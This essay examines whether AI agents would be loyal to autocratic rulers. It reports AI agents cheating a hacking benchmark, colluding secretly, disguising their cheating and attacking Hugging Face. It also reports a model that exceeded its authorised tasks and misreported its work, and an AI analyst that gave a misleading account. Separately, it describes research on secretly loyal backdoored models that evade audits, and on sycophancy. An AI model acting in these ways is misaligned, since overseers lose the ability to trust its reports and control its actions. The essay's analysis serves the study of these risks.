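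With loyal AI agents, a ruler could kill his rivals without having to rely on mediocre loyalists afterwards, so he would have one less reason to spare his rivals. AI might also make precautions less burdensome for him, for instance by automating surveillance and arrests. If C falls from 4 to 1 in the first example, perfect competence raises the ruler's payoff only from 7 to 7.5. He would then have little reason to care whether his police could tell real plotters from harmless people, because C measures the burden on him and not the harm to those he arrests.

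### Would the ruler get good advice?

These calculations depend heavily on honest reporting. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that a ruler can lose control to an intermediary who never openly disobeys him. After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports went forward and which waited. The emperor still had the right to decide everything, but he based his decisions on what they put before him. AI systems that search, rank, summarise and draft for a leader would be in much the same position, and approving a polished draft is easier than checking it.

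Niu also points to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Developers often train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A sycophantic AI adviser could be able, obedient and impossible to bribe, and still leave the ruler as badly informed as Ceaușescu was. In that case AI would remove the check that people provide when they refuse orders, but much of the bad government would remain.

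The historical part of this argument is stronger than the statistical part. Using data from 2016 to 2024, Niu finds that countries with more capable and more digital governments have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. These governments may be dealing with failures out of public view, as Niu suspects, or they may have fewer failures. Either way, we can't tell from these records whether their leaders have lost control to AI systems.

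### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar has also argued that AI could concentrate power without a coup or any obvious end to democracy. *Extreme power concentration*, her profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from how widely people still share power. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%. But checks and balances developed over centuries among people working at human speed, and a small group with a vast and very fast AI workforce might get around them without breaking a law. For example, a legislature that needs a year to investigate one decision can't supervise an organisation that makes thousands of comparable decisions in a week.

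The economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that industrial countries built welfare states partly to head off revolution, and that their elites have needed healthy, educated people to staff factories and armies. If AI and robots did this work, the elites would have less reason to pay for schools or accept democratic limits. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic. Davidson similarly said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a country would no longer need an empowered and healthy population to compete.

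Refusing illegal orders would help little here, because no one would have to give any. People could lose their bargaining power even if AI agents followed the law perfectly. But a gradual process gives voters, courts and rival companies time to react, and Carvalho's outcome requires machines to replace most human work, which a coup does not.

At least one dispute over who sets the terms has already occurred, between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes it as a warning shot. A company that can refuse a government's terms is a check on that government. But a few executives make that decision, and Forethought considers company executives the people most likely to create secret loyalties.

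## Would AI agents be loyal, and to whom?

AI agents would spare a ruler the choice between loyalty and competence only if they obeyed him and the more capable ones weren't much more likely to betray him. No ruler seems to have put AI agents in charge of his security yet, so the evidence comes from AI companies' own systems and from experiments.

### Do abler agents obey less?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI didn't know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated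 the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

OpenAI ran the agents in separate environments. On 8 July, one agent that had judged its task impossible to solve honestly set up a message board on a shared internal server. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and they soon found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to disguise what they had done. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

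This would alarm a ruler, but the agents were trying to pass a test, which differs from the betrayal that Egorov and Sonin describe. No enemy had bribed them, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Still, agents ordered to reduce the number of plots against a ruler might falsify the reports instead. He would also find it hard to play his agents off against each other, as rulers have often done with ministers, if hundreds of them could quietly cooperate. A reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* that at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

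ExploitGym may have brought out unusually bad behaviour. It instructs agents to hack, and the investigators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to one week and excluded the causes from its scope, so the inquiry doesn't establish how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work.

There is also some evidence on whether disobedience grows with ability. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). But OpenAI's head of safety said it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its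 authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done (cited in Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI therefore made much the same choice as an insecure ruler when it kept the less able model in service because it was more obedient.

If every new model followed this pattern, the trade-off would return, but the comparison covers only two models. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the question either. An internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent" did most of the hacking, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol did about 5% of it. Without knowing how many copies of each were running, we can't tell which was more inclined to misbehave.

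In theory, an AI agent that can distinguish a test from real use could wait to misbehave until nobody is checking, much as a competent vizier can wait for a plot that will succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because there is evidence that the model can recognise tests. But this skill threatens a ruler only if the agent has an aim that conflicts with his. Neither of these incidents involved an agent siding with its owner's enemies.

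### The people behind the agent

The people who build and maintain an AI agent could be tempted by a bribe, even if the agent has no use for one. If one of them gave the agent a secret loyalty, the ruler would depend on that person's honesty and have little means of checking it, as he once did with the vizier.

A model can favour someone even if nobody intended it to. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI acknowledged this and called it unintended, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026).

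In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built disloyal models to see whether auditors could catch them. They used three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Each version behaved normally unless a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. It then encouraged the user to act, for example through political violence. All three versions did this in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician would have benefited.

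The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They tried five techniques, including asking a model about its loyalties. None revealed anything when the auditors knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts. Without the name, Petri, an automated auditing tool, also couldn't reliably tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones.

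The 17% was five replies out of thirty, and unmodified models gave no such replies, so an auditor who suspects the right person and keeps asking may well notice something. But when the tampered examples made up a smaller share of the training data, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than about 3% of attempts, even when the auditor knew the name.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate how suspicious samples of the data were. Of the samples with the highest rating, five out of seven were tampered examples in one dataset, three out of five in a second and one out of three in a third, where tampering was rarest. These numbers are tiny, though finding one tampered example is enough to start an investigation. But a government that buys an AI system may never see its training data.

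These models were far from being able to help someone seize a country. They were small, and their loyalty was narrow and didn't appear reliably in unfamiliar conversations. A state with better data could probably do better. But Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that examine a model's internal workings, and those methods might catch what their auditors missed.

Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than bad aims that a model develops by accident. Defenders can copy a suspected attack method and study the traces it leaves, although he calls this a weak argument. They can monitor the instructions that staff give to AI researchers, because an insider would probably need their help. If they catch a culprit, they can keep him from trying again. They can also have models from different companies check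 each other, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all.

Banerjee also thinks the list of suspects is short, with roughly 25 high-priority names, such as senior officials and company heads, or 500 to 2,000 if auditors include technical insiders. Testing 25 names against 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations. A government could surely afford that, although Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad list. Testing 2,000 names would take four million conversations, and 100 triggers might not be nearly enough.

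A ruler who can't be sure of detecting a secret loyalty in his AI faces the same trade-off when he chooses engineers. An able engineer can judge whether auditors would detect his tampering, much as an able vizier can judge whether a plot will succeed. A mediocre engineer would worry about botching the tampering, so he would demand a larger bribe. A frightened ruler might therefore prefer mediocre engineers and accept worse AI. Automating the engineers' work would spare him this choice, but Banerjee expects attackers to wait until then, because a disloyal AI doing that work could pass its loyalty on to every later model.

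### Would the models refuse?

Even an agent that isn't secretly loyal to someone else might refuse to help a dictator. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios drawn from the history of authoritarian rule, including building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation and using customers' data to target a company's critics. He presented the scenarios at six levels of difficulty, from an open request to an innocent-looking programming task.

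Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall spread a request over several turns of conversation, Claude and GPT still resisted and DeepSeek complied every time. But all five models almost always complied when asked for a routine change to software that plainly served a repressive purpose. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what it was for. In a rare exception, Claude declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents.

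Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings when he published the results. Companies have also released newer models since then, which may do better or worse. Still, the failure on programming tasks matters because a government would probably assign the work in that form. A ruler could break up a surveillance project into hundreds of jobs, none of which looks objectionable alone. He could also choose the most compliant model. Hall points out that his test can't measure what a company head could do by changing the model.

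It isn't obvious that models should refuse more often. Hall presents the opposing case that the same request might be legitimate administration in one country and repression in another, and that a model usually lacks the information to tell which. If it refuses an elected government, a private company has in effect overruled the voters. Pete Hegseth made this complaint in the US government's dispute with Anthropic, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Hall thinks models should at least recognise what they are helping to build, but that doesn't settle who decides when they should stop.

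### Enforcers and information

A ruler with obedient AI would still need people to carry out his orders. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI helps autocrats identify their opponents, but that enforcement still depends on the people who make the arrests, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran illustrates the difference between AI surveillance and armed force. The government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, and the regime relied on men who were willing to shoot to end it. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

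Anastasopoulos and Lian also doubt that AI can show a ruler whom to arrest. A system for finding dangerous people needs a threshold for flagging someone. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and create new grievances, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If ten people in a million are genuine threats and the system is right about 99% of people, it will flag nearly all of the ten along with about 10,000 innocent people.

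They conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but that claim is too strong. Computing power can make the system more accurate, and a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about as many false alarms as correct ones. AI agents could also cheaply investigate the 10,000. A second check that was as accurate as the original one and made independent mistakes would leave only about 100 innocent people under suspicion.

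The harder problem is that both checks might rely on the same bad data. People who know the state is watching use coded language or leave their phones at home. Local officials hide trouble when their superiors want calm and exaggerate it when they want vigilance. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) found that AI censorship in China became less accurate where there had been more repression, especially in times of crisis, which is when a ruler most needs accurate information.

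The adviser might add its own distortions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin model an AI that has more information than the person it advises and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels. It tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe, though better-informed people receive better advice. People who don't understand this tilt mistake flattery for information. Those who do can correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less because the advice responds less to the facts.

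This model doesn't include a ruler, plotter or bribe, but if its logic applied to a dictator, the isolation that makes him need an adviser would also make the advice worse. He could try to train his AI purely for accuracy, but then he would have to reward it for telling him things he didn't want to hear.

One reply to Lian is that full automation would remove the need for enforcers. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, predicts that AI will automate violence as well as surveillance. If robots could do soldiers' work, only the people who maintained them could shirk or defect. Lian's objection is therefore strong for now but would weaken as machines took over more jobs. Banerjee thinks it may be a long time before anyone can control robots on this scale. Bad information would still be a problem after full automation, but it would be less dangerous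 for the ruler, who could survive many more mistakes if no one could remove him.

### Safeguards and who would want them

A ruler who fears that somebody else controls his AI should welcome safeguards such as audits and a second supplier. He has much less reason to accept the safeguards that protect the public from him: AI that puts the law above his orders, and a command structure that stops him from using all of his forces at once.

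AI that follows the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would help most against a sudden coup, which is plainly illegal. It would help less against a leader who first filled the legislature and courts with his supporters, because the law might then permit what he wanted. When the law is disputed, whoever decides which ruling the AI accepts gains a great deal of power. Hall's results also raise a practical difficulty, because an agent can't apply the law to a project whose purpose it doesn't recognise.

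Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several companies and get their evaluation tools from different sources than the systems being evaluated. The Hugging Face investigation supports the second recommendation. The investigators had so little time that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, although GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. One of these analysis agents described a malicious and deceptive act so mildly that the investigators called its account substantially misleading. But buying from several companies works only while several have comparable models, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one will pull ahead.

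Under divided command, no single person could direct all of a country's military AI. Several officers might each control part of it, or a large deployment might need several approvals. Commanders would object that this slows the response to an attack. Divided command protects a government only if the other forces would act against a part that rebelled, and in past coups the other forces have often stood aside. If every part ran on copies of one model, a secret loyalty in that model could defeat the protection.

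Audits depend on access, which the organisation under audit usually controls. OpenAI chose the period that the Hugging Face investigators could examine, and they couldn't run the main model involved. Kwon and colleagues warn that models may recognise tests and that someone with access to the training process could corrupt the monitoring system too. They want strict limits on that access, including for executives. *How do secret loyalties differ* argues that defenders have an advantage because an outside attacker must pass through an interface the defenders control. But a company head or a president isn't an outsider, and the defenders may work for him.

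A leader could also order his engineers to remove a safeguard that got in his way. A ruler above the law can promise to leave the safeguards alone, but nobody can hold him to it, which is the same commitment problem that applies to a vizier's wage. The safeguards would have to be in place, with people able to defend them, before he replaced the officers and officials who might refuse his orders.
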